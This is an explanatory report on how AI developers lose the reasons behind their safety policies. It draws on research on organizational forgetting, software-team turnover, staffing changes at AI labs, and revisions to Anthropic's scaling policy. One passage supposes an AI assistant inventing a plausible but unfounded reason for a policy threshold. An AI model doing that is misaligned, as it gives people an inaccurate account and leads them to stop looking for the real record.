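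The researchers propose several causes: staff turnover, complacency after a long period without serious errors, reorganization and changes in culture, tension with investors, and new executives. Turnover and reorganization can destroy knowledge. But a company whose investors want more new drugs may remember its last error perfectly well and still move money from preventing another one back to patents.

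Testing might also decline for harmless reasons. A company that has just withdrawn a drug has a specific problem to investigate and can stop testing once it finds the answer. Regulators may have required some of the trials, so testing could also decline because the company had met its obligations.

The mining results have the same ambiguity. Madsen thought that a death reminds people to pay more attention to safety procedures they already have. If so, the miners knew the procedures before the accident and still knew them five years later, when they were taking less care. The accident rate shows that behaviour changed back, but not whether anyone had forgotten why the precautions mattered.

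One way to tell whether people have neglected the lesson or lost it would be to remind them of it. A short reminder should be enough if they have only neglected it, but if they have lost it, somebody will have to work it out again or find it in a file.

Suppose an AI developer cuts the outside testing of its filter from forty hours to ten. The head of policy may not know what the testing was for, or she may know and have decided to match a competitor's release date. The published policy would look the same either way. Better records would help if she didn't know the purpose of the testing, but would do very little if she cut it to meet the date.

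### Knowledge that nobody needs for years

Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, points out that an organization that repeats a mistake may have learned from the first one and then forgotten, though people tend to conclude that it never learned. The paper argues that researchers should study forgetting in its own right. An organization that never learned needs a better inquiry, but one that forgot needs a way to retain what its inquiry found, and that inquiry may have been excellent.

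In Broekema's account, an organization is always both learning and forgetting. It learns faster than it forgets during a crisis and for some time afterwards. Eventually the two rates balance, and then it steadily loses lessons until the next crisis. How well it copes with that crisis depends partly on how long the quiet period lasted.

People may need to remember a safety lesson for years without applying it. During that time, they can forget why a protocol exists and when to use it. They can also lose the cues that would remind them of it, such as a form, a sign or a colleague who was there when the lesson was learned.

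Broekema also expects more forgetting when one unit learns a lesson, another stores it and a third applies it. The risk should be lowest when the same people do all three, and highest when the lesson comes from an outside inquiry. A developer is in one of the riskier positions if its policy staff write a provision, its lawyers keep the files and a separate team runs the tests. Broekema bases these expectations on earlier literature and presents no new data.

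Regular exercises can keep a lesson in use between crises. To check that the team remembers the reason for the virus test as well as the procedure, someone at the developer could propose comparing each model with the previous one and see whether anyone objects and can explain why.

Liu and Triantis (2024), in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, put a similar cycle into a computer simulation. They treat attention and knowledge as two stocks. A serious error raises attention, which otherwise erodes. Knowledge then moves towards the level of attention to safety:

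- when attention is higher, knowledge grows each month by the gap divided by the time it takes to learn;
- when attention is lower, knowledge shrinks each month by the gap divided by the time it takes to forget.

Suppose a company's knowledge is at 50 and an accident raises its attention to 80. If learning takes six months, knowledge at first grows by 5 points a month. If attention instead drops to 20 and forgetting takes a year, knowledge at first shrinks by 2.5 points a month.

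The simulation suggests that companies that emphasize safety accumulate less knowledge from failure because they have fewer errors. Liu and Triantis say they add no new data, and they build the cycle of learning and forgetting into the model, so their results can't confirm that real companies follow it. Their equation for knowledge also has no term for turnover, so a company in the model that stays attentive keeps everything it knows even if all its staff leave. That is hard to believe given the Mississippi ambulance records.

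### Real incidents and imagined dangers

The accident records suggest that staff at AI developers are likely to remember the reasons for a safety provision longer if it was a response to a vivid incident than if it concerns a danger nobody has seen. In the mines, a death had a larger and longer effect than a minor accident, and a death at a mine affected that mine far more than a death elsewhere did. An attack that staff have only imagined is even more remote than an accident at another site.

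The prediction goes beyond what the studies tested, because none of them included a danger that had never occurred. Successful launches, like imagined attacks, leave no wreckage to examine, but they are real events.

A developer could test the prediction on its own staff. Suppose it has the virus provision and a rule that models under test may not touch customers' files, written after one of its models deleted some. Three years later, it could ask employees to explain both rules and compare their answers with notes from the time. The comparison would be fair only if the rules were about equally old and came up about equally often in people's work. It would also help to include a provision about an imagined danger whose drafters left a full written account. If staff explained that provision as accurately as the rule about customers' files, the record would seem to matter more than the incident.

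People may remember a vivid incident but only part of the reasoning behind the rule. Everyone at the company might remember the deleted files but not which safeguards the drafters considered and rejected. Staff might then feel confident that they understand the rule and see no need to look for the notes.

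## Software teams and the reasons behind design decisions

Programmers often have to change code that somebody else wrote, and to do it safely they may need to know why the author wrote it that way. Researchers who study software teams have therefore asked directly about missing reasons, unlike those who studied shipyards, ambulances and mines. AI developers are also software companies, so their staff probably have similar habits.

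### What the authors of a program know

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that documents can't preserve everything that a program's developers know about it. He treats their understanding as the main product of programming, and the code and its documentation as secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

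His main example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have ruined the design's simplicity. The first group spotted this instantly and suggested simple alternatives.

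Other programmers later took over the second group's compiler without help from the original authors. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the problem only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He considers it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and thinks a new team would usually do better to discard the program and start again. New programmers can learn the theory, but only by working closely with people who already have it.

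This is a strong conclusion to draw from a few cases that Naur had seen or heard about. The compiler case shows that good documentation can be insufficient even for a motivated team, but not how much the documentation helped, since no group tried to do the same work without it. Naur bases the claim of impossibility on a philosophical argument. To have a theory, a person must recognize which new situations resemble the old ones, and he thinks nobody can reduce that ability to written rules.

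If Naur is right, a memo could preserve only part of the rationale for the invented virus provision. A newcomer who had read about the pilot and the rejected thresholds would probably see the problem with comparing each model to the previous one. But the developer might later build a model that carries out most of a project by itself, so that novices hardly need to know anything. Someone who had drafted the provision might realize at once that the number of questions novices can answer no longer measures the danger well, while a newcomer might keep counting correct answers because the memo discusses nothing else. Naur probably overstates the difficulty, since a memo that plainly stated the original worry would give the newcomer a fair chance of seeing that the measure no longer works.

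### How developers find out why

Programmers at Microsoft reported that the reasons behind code were hard to find even while many of the people who wrote it still worked there. For *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed the company's developers twice and interviewed eleven of them. In the first survey, 66% of the 104 software engineers agreed that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem for them, a higher share than for any other problem on the list.

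In the same survey, 56% of the engineers had serious trouble understanding code that someone else had written, but only 17% had serious trouble with code they had written themselves a while ago. Engineers seem to remember their own work fairly well, or can at least reconstruct it, so most of the loss may occur when code passes from one person to another. However, the engineers had spent an average of only 2.6 years on their current code, so the survey is weaker evidence of how well people remember decisions from ten years ago.

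When developers wanted to understand a piece of code, they first studied it and watched it run. If that failed, they asked a colleague in person. Almost every team had a "team historian", often the team lead, who had usually worked on the code the longest and answered most questions about it. Developers seldom consulted design documents because the internal websites had no usable search and nobody could be sure that a document still matched the code.

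Developers who got an answer hardly ever wrote it down, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Adding a comment to the code took effort and could trigger a review. Some developers felt that what they had learned wasn't authoritative enough to record, or worried that a comment under their name would lead others to treat them as the expert. An employee who learned from the biologist why the virus threshold is two might hesitate to add a note to an official policy for the same reasons.

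Interviewees said people write and review design documents and then almost never update them, but respondents to the second survey said their teams kept about half of them up to date. LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile the two accounts. Fewer than a fifth of the people they invited answered each survey, and those counted as agreeing included people who only somewhat agreed. The 66% figure is good evidence that missing reasons are a common problem, but it doesn't measure how often teams forget them.

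LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, avoided suggesting problems to their respondents. They asked 179 Microsoft developers what hard questions about code they had recently faced, then sorted the answers into 21 categories. Rationale was the largest, with 42 reports:

| Question about rationale | Reports |
|---|---|
| Why wasn't it done this other way? | 15 |
| Why was it done this way? | 14 |
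| Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack? | 9 |
| How did this ever work? | 4 |

LaToza and Myers warn that these counts don't show how often the questions come up, since developers may have listed the ones they remembered best. But the questions closely match what a safety policy leaves out. A later editor should ask the third question about the forty hours of outside testing.

Neither survey recorded how often developers gave up on finding a reason, or accepted a wrong one.

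### How many people a project can lose

Programmers use the term "truck factor" for the number of people who would have to leave a project before it was in serious trouble. A project with a truck factor of one depends on a single person. The term comes from the idea that a truck might hit a team member.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, developed a way to estimate it from a project's recorded history of changes. They first score how well each developer is likely to know each file:

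score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and A is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if this score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file. By this formula, someone who creates a file and never changes it again remains an author until a colleague has changed it about ten times.

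The method then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. In a project of 100 files, Anna might be the only author of 40 and Ben the only author of another 30. Without Anna, 60 files still have an author, but without both only 30 do, so the truck factor is two.

Most projects depend on very few people. Of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The main exception was the Linux operating system, with a truck factor of 57. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,932 popular projects and found that 57% had a truck factor of one.

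Developers often doubted these estimates. In the earlier study, Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if it lost the people the study had identified. Among the 62 projects with usable answers, developers agreed for 39%, partly agreed for 10%, and disagreed for 43%, usually because they thought others could take over. One developer objected that the truck factor is mostly about losing institutional memory, which no automatic method can measure unless all of a project's communication is public.

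When asked what would protect a project, the GitHub developers mentioned documentation far more often than anything else. They were saying what they thought would help, so their answers don't necessarily conflict with the Microsoft surveys, in which developers described what they did. One project lost its main author without getting into trouble, and a developer there credited its comprehensive documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. The project had both before the author left, so it isn't clear whether documentation alone would have been enough.

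### What happens after the key people leave

In the larger study, 315 projects (16%) lost all their key developers at some point, and 128 of those (41%) survived because someone else took over. One person was usually enough. In about half of the surviving projects, everyone who took over had already contributed before the key developers left, so they may have known some of the reasons behind earlier design decisions.

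Less prominent projects did much worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found that about 90% had lost all their key developers at least once. Only 27% of these attracted a new key developer. Part of the gap may come from how the studies define a departure. Avelino and colleagues count a developer as gone only if someone else was still contributing at least a year later, so they would miss a project that everyone dropped at once. Nourry and colleagues describe no such condition.

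A project can survive without its new developers learning why the original ones made their decisions. A new developer counts as a key developer after writing or changing enough of the files, and could do this by replacing code without ever learning why it was there. Naur would have recommended much the same. These survival rates are therefore better evidence of whether work continues than of whether anyone understands the original decisions. Avelino and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to closed-source projects, where a company can pay somebody to take over. An AI developer can easily appoint a new owner for its virus test, but that person may understand the threshold no better than a volunteer understands the code of an abandoned project they have just taken over.

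Knowledge may also disappear in bursts. Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, examined Google's Chrome browser and a project at the communications company Avaya. They used records of who last changed each line of code, and treated a file as abandoned once at least 90% of its owners had left. They then borrowed a method that banks use to estimate how much they could lose in a bad period as well as on average.

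In its worst quarters, the Avaya project lost 3.8 times as much knowledge as in an average quarter. A steady persistence rate, like those in the production studies, would not show the larger loss in a month when several drafters of a policy left together.

Rigby and colleagues also found that the truck factor exaggerates losses, probably because it removes the most important people first, while many of the people who actually leave are less important. They then used records of who had worked on what to choose successors for the departed developers' files. They chose the right person 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome, which suggests that managers can't rely on such records alone to find the remaining people who understand a decision.

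People can also become unavailable without leaving the company. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard (2021) interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and collected 41 situations in which a project had lost knowledge. He found that an internal transfer can be as damaging as a resignation. One developer described a team that had handed over its work and was then too busy with another project to answer questions. Interviewees also described trying to guess the intent of code.

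### When an AI model writes the code

All these measures assume that whoever submits code understands it. That assumption is less safe at a company where AI models write most of the code. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many of the design decisions were Claude's. An engineer might have planned a program in detail and left only the coding to Claude, or might have asked for a result and accepted whatever worked.

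*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects estimates of developers' expertise, including the truck factor. If an engineer submits thirty files that a model wrote, the formula above counts her as the creator of all thirty, even if she only skimmed them. A project could then appear to have four knowledgeable authors when none of them can explain its design. Such a program might be dead in Naur's sense as soon as it is finished, because no team ever had its theory.

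Policies could develop the same problem. If a model drafted the virus provision and proposed a threshold of two, the head of policy might approve it because it sounded reasonable. Employees would then have no pilot or argument to remember. This isn't strictly organizational forgetting, because the company never had the knowledge, but employees would be just as poorly equipped to judge a proposed change.

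Working with an AI model can leave a better record of a design decision than working alone, because the conversation contains the instructions and any alternatives the model offered, while a person working alone may write nothing down. This helps only if the company keeps the conversation and links it to the finished text. A later reader would also have to check whether the reasons in the conversation were the ones that persuaded the people who approved the decision.

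AI assistants could also help people find older records. Microsoft's developers avoided design documents partly because they couldn't search them properly, and an assistant that searches by meaning could find the memo on the pilot even if it were titled "uplift notes v2 final". It could also draft a note after a hallway conversation, reducing the effort that kept developers from recording what they learned. It would help less with their other complaint, that they couldn't tell whether a document was still accurate.

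An assistant can't retrieve a reason that nobody recorded, but it might make up a convincing one. If an employee asks why the threshold is two, the assistant could suggest that regulators often use a doubling as a warning sign. The employee might believe this and stop looking, whereas a colleague who didn't know would probably have sent her to the biologist. Showing the original document with every answer would reduce this risk, because the employee could see when there was no document.

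### How a policy differs from a program

A safety policy is much easier to annotate than a large program. One of the systems Naur describes had about 200,000 lines of code, and nobody could write a useful history of every line. A policy is short enough for its drafters to add a paragraph to each provision explaining its purpose and the alternatives they rejected. They could also keep the policy in a version control system, which records who made each change and lets them explain why. When Microsoft's developers were trying to understand code, they spent about 16% of that time reading such explanations or comparing versions, so people do seem to use a record when it is attached to what they are working on.

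But a policy is harder to check than code. A programmer who removes a line because she doesn't see the point of it may learn that it mattered when the program crashes or fails an automated test, but a policy editor who changes the comparison in the virus provision gets no such warning.

Software tests don't catch every misunderstanding either. Naur points out that programmers can often make a change in several ways that all work correctly, even though some conflict with the program's theory. The compiler group's proposals were of this kind, and it took the original authors to see what was wrong with them. Tests can almost never show whether a change to a safety policy fits the reasons behind it, so the developer needs somebody who knows those reasons to review each change before it takes effect.

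## Turnover, hiring and reorganization at AI developers

Whether anyone at a developer can review a policy change in this way depends partly on who still works there. No large AI developer seems to have an audited public figure for how often its safety staff leave. The available evidence is less direct and consists of outside firms' counts from online profiles, the headcount in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, and news reports about particular people and teams.

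### How many new employees stay for two years

The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. It looked at people each company had hired at least two years earlier and counted how many were still there after two years. The last column of the table gives the result as a yearly rate, assuming people leave at a steady pace.

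| Company | Still there after two years | Implied share leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Meta's figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately.

Some news accounts changed SignalFire's definition of the 80% figure. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that it applied to employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had joined a month earlier and had hardly had time to leave. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, gave the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023, which is closer to SignalFire's wording, though SignalFire doesn't give those dates.

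The definition matters because Anthropic had few employees at the time. Its headcount rose from 85 to 300 in a single year, probably 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The 80% therefore covers a few hundred people at most, who had chosen to join a small, little-known company, and it may not apply to the thousands who have joined since. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) similarly noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's short histories make their retention hard to assess.

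SignalFire also depends on what people write about themselves on LinkedIn. Jackson mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their public profiles, and a count like SignalFire's would still list them as Anthropic employees. If many people are slow to update their profiles, the true retention rates are lower at every company in the table.

SignalFire also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it invests in AI companies and helps them recruit. Two months after the report, it published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), hiring advice prepared with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. Nothing suggests that SignalFire adjusted the numbers, but it had a reason to present them enthusiastically.

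The next edition, SignalFire (2026), has no new retention figures for the AI developers, but it reports that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave, presumably per year. Meta is one of the twelve, and its two-year figure implies more than double that rate. The 9% figure covers engineers with any length of service, while the two-year figure covers all staff in their first two years. New employees probably leave more often than established ones, so the yearly rates in the table may be too high for somebody who has already been at a developer for five years.

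### How fast the developers have grown

Hiring has changed these companies much more than departures have. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The growth rates are yearly averages since 2022.

| Developer | Growth per year | 100 people in 2022 would be, four years later | Hires for each person who left |
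|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | About 4,000 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 97% | About 1,500 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 260 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

Zeki left out managers, executives and people in non-technical jobs, so it would miss many of the people who write a safety policy, check it for legal problems or approve the final text. The policy teams may have grown at quite different rates from the research teams.

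Zeki's numbers allow a rough check on SignalFire's. Suppose OpenAI starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers and ends it with 197. If it hires 5.7 people for every one who leaves, it gains a net 4.7 people per departure, so about 21 people left. That is 14% of the average number employed during the year. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 4%. Both rates are lower than SignalFire's, but both sources put Anthropic's rate below OpenAI's. The calculation combines a single year's hiring ratio with growth averaged over several years, so it can't show which source is more accurate.

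Google DeepMind made about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023, but the ratio later fell to 2. More departures or slower hiring could each have lowered it. Several well-known researchers left in the summer of 2026, but the published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

Anthropic had about 940 employees in total at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its listing documents, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least 82% of the staff on the later date had therefore joined within the previous 21 months, and the share is higher if any of the original 940 had left.

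*Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's November 2026 estimate that the median employee had been at Anthropic for roughly nine months. Growth alone would produce almost the same median, so the estimate doesn't imply that employees leave quickly. Anthropic's headcount doubled about every eight and a half months between the two dates in the filing. If a company keeps growing at that rate and nobody leaves, half its staff will always have been there for less than eight and a half months.

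Many of the newcomers do work that doesn't involve safety policies. According to the company report described in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Junior people also fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. A typical new researcher at Anthropic has therefore worked elsewhere and may know how another developer tests its models, but wasn't there for Anthropic's earlier decisions.

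Money has probably helped to keep people at Anthropic. According to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, Andrew Benson, who runs a firm that tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that very few employees leave, because they know what they would give up. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day and a further 35% after the company publishes its results for the year. If Benson is right, low turnover before the listing is a poor guide to turnover in 2027.

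### OpenAI's safety teams

None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees, so the only evidence about safety staff is who held which job. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams most often. In December 2023, its Safety Systems team worked on preventing misuse of existing models and its Superalignment team worked on the safety of much more capable future ones, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

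OpenAI's Safety Systems has had three heads since 2023. Lilian Weng led it until 2024. Her successor was Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and whose work included testing for dangerous capabilities. He left in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the reorganization was the second in less than two years to make OpenAI's safety organization report to a head of research.

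Later that month, OpenAI reorganized the Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. This team was the closest to OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

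The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the result. Both agree that different senior people now look after different dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team has the whole picture any more, while OpenAI says Jain does. A biologist who helped set a threshold could still be running the biological tests, and so could answer questions about it. It is less clear who would remember a decision that affected all the risks, such as how much evidence the company should require before declaring that a model has reached a threshold.

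David Robinson, another experienced employee, left OpenAI in the autumn. He had joined in 2023 as head of policy planning and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He then published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that he had led Safety Systems since 2024, which conflicts with the reports about Heidecke. Robinson probably led a smaller team within it. Mint also lists OpenAI's head of ethics and its chief futurist among the people who left in 2026.

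This is a lot of change, but it doesn't give a turnover rate, because journalists rarely report on the mid-level testers who stay for years, as they do when a head of safety resigns. Heidecke was at OpenAI for about five years, a long time at such a fast-growing company, and could have passed on a good deal of what he knew before he left. Sam Altman has also run the company throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023.

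### Founders and long-serving staff

Anthropic has had much more continuity in its leadership. Its policy assigns one executive, the responsible scaling officer, to oversee how the company carries it out. Co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, would succeed him.

Anthropic's founders also intend to keep control. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, while a separate trust chooses a majority of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely.

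A founder is well placed to remember why the company has a safety policy, but may never have known the details of a particular test. At the invented developer, the chief executive might remember why the company worries about novices and viruses, yet have missed the meeting where the biologist argued against a threshold of three. The company also needs less senior staff to stay if it is to remember such details, and the cover of Anthropic's filing does not show how long they stay.

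A resignation can also make it seem that a concern is leaving the company when remaining employees still share it. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, two current employees publicly supported some of what he had said: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's worry was evidently still common among people who had stayed.

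Google DeepMind had the same chief executive, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, until August 2026, when he handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. Hassabis said he would become DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind can therefore still draw on what he remembers, though he may no longer be present when his successor's staff revise a rule. In a 2026 article, Nolan names many researchers who have left DeepMind but does not say whether any worked on its safety policy.

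That article reports that 13 of the 29 named authors of the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other projects within a year. Outsiders can check the departures because the paper lists its authors. If a developer published the names of everyone who had drafted each version of its safety policy, outsiders could also count how many of the people who know the reasons behind it have left.

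### Where people go when they leave

Employees who leave an AI developer often join another one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved there in 2024. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It considered part of this imbalance unsurprising because Anthropic is a fashionable startup and DeepMind has a larger, longer-serving staff to recruit from.

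Zeki's more recent figures show the same pattern. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Some people who leave AI developers later return. In July 2026 The Information reported that Weng was returning to OpenAI after co-founding Thinking Machines Lab. She was to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. OpenAI therefore regained a former head of Safety Systems, though in a different job, in the same month that it lost her successor. Barret Zoph also returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines but then left again, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

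Knowledge that one developer loses may therefore survive at another. According to the second Axios article, the most sought-after researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments, as well as what is in papers and code. Someone who argued over a threshold at one company could warn another company about the same mistake. If the biologist from the invented developer joined a rival, the rival might well have a better virus test as a result.

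Her old employer would benefit much less. She could explain the threshold of two if someone called, but she would have no obligation to help and would be working for a competitor. Her new colleagues would also have to be careful. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, alleging that OpenAI used internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. A company that fears such a lawsuit may tell new staff not to discuss their last employer's internal documents, including a memo on why a safety rule exists.

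People who leave on bad terms are even harder to consult. According to Kommersant, OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organization. Neither side is likely to want to discuss whatever the researchers knew about past decisions.

Google DeepMind has barred some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they stop work, while paying their normal salaries, according to Nolan's 2025 article. If any of them helped write a safety rule, DeepMind could spend a day of that time asking them about it.

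## What the published policies record of their own reasons

When the people who drafted a rule have left or moved to other work, their successors can still read what the company published about it. Outsiders can read it too, so published policies are the easiest of a developer's knowledge stores to examine. A reader can compare the reason the company gave for adopting a provision with the reason it gave for changing it. If the later reason addresses the earlier one, somebody at the company probably remembered the original reason or looked it up.

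A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the company may have discussed the old reason in an internal memo, or remembered it and chosen not to mention it.

### How often the policies change

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in September 2023, and the company had revised it eight times by July 2026. The dates and changes in the table, except for the note on pausing, come from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

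| Version | In force from | Days since the last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New capability thresholds; less frequent and more flexible testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | More thresholds; no more promise to define later levels in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
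| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite; no more promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power over outside reviews for the trust that helps to oversee the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Threshold for automated research changed again; fewer staff see complete risk reports |

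A version lasted about four months on average, but five of the eight intervals were shorter than seven weeks. Frequent revision could help staff remember the reasons for a policy, because they have to reread it and discuss what it is for, but each edit is also another chance to delete an explanation.

OpenAI has changed its policy less often. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023 and the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. It announced another rewrite in August 2026 but does not seem to have published it by late November.

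Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and September 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the latest revision raises security for three types of dangerous capability and adds tiers that Google tracks below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These tiers let Google respond before a model reaches a red line, but readers can't tell from the new levels alone why the old ones seemed inadequate.

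Anthropic seems to publish the most detailed explanations, so most of the provisions below are Anthropic's. This also makes it the easiest company to criticize, because readers can find inconsistencies only in reasons that a developer has published.

### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

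When Anthropic explained the promise's removal in 2026, it said it had also hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies and that these would become industry standards or inform laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. This matches what Anthropic wrote in October 2024, that its goal since the first version had been to offer an example others might draw on. The earlier record matters because a company could easily misremember its motives after more than two years.

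Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 because, in its view, the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who took over responsibility for the policy in 2024, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

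This explanation deals with both original purposes. On the first, Anthropic argues that society should care about the total danger, though it does not deny that a pause would limit the danger from its own models. On the second, it said that parts of its plan had worked and others had not. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's assessment was that OpenAI and DeepMind had developed frameworks and two American state laws had adopted the idea, but people still didn't agree on how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly.

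It is less clear what changed Anthropic's mind. Competition was not new, and Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

thezvi notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. If newcomers tend to discard rules whose reasons they never learned, this is what we would expect to see. But Kaplan had been there from the beginning and defended the change too, and the published explanation discusses the old reasons at some length. Anthropic probably set aside a reason that it still remembered.

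In thezvi's view, Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, though he credits it for saying so openly. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also raises the worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

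The original concern remained after the promise was gone. In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

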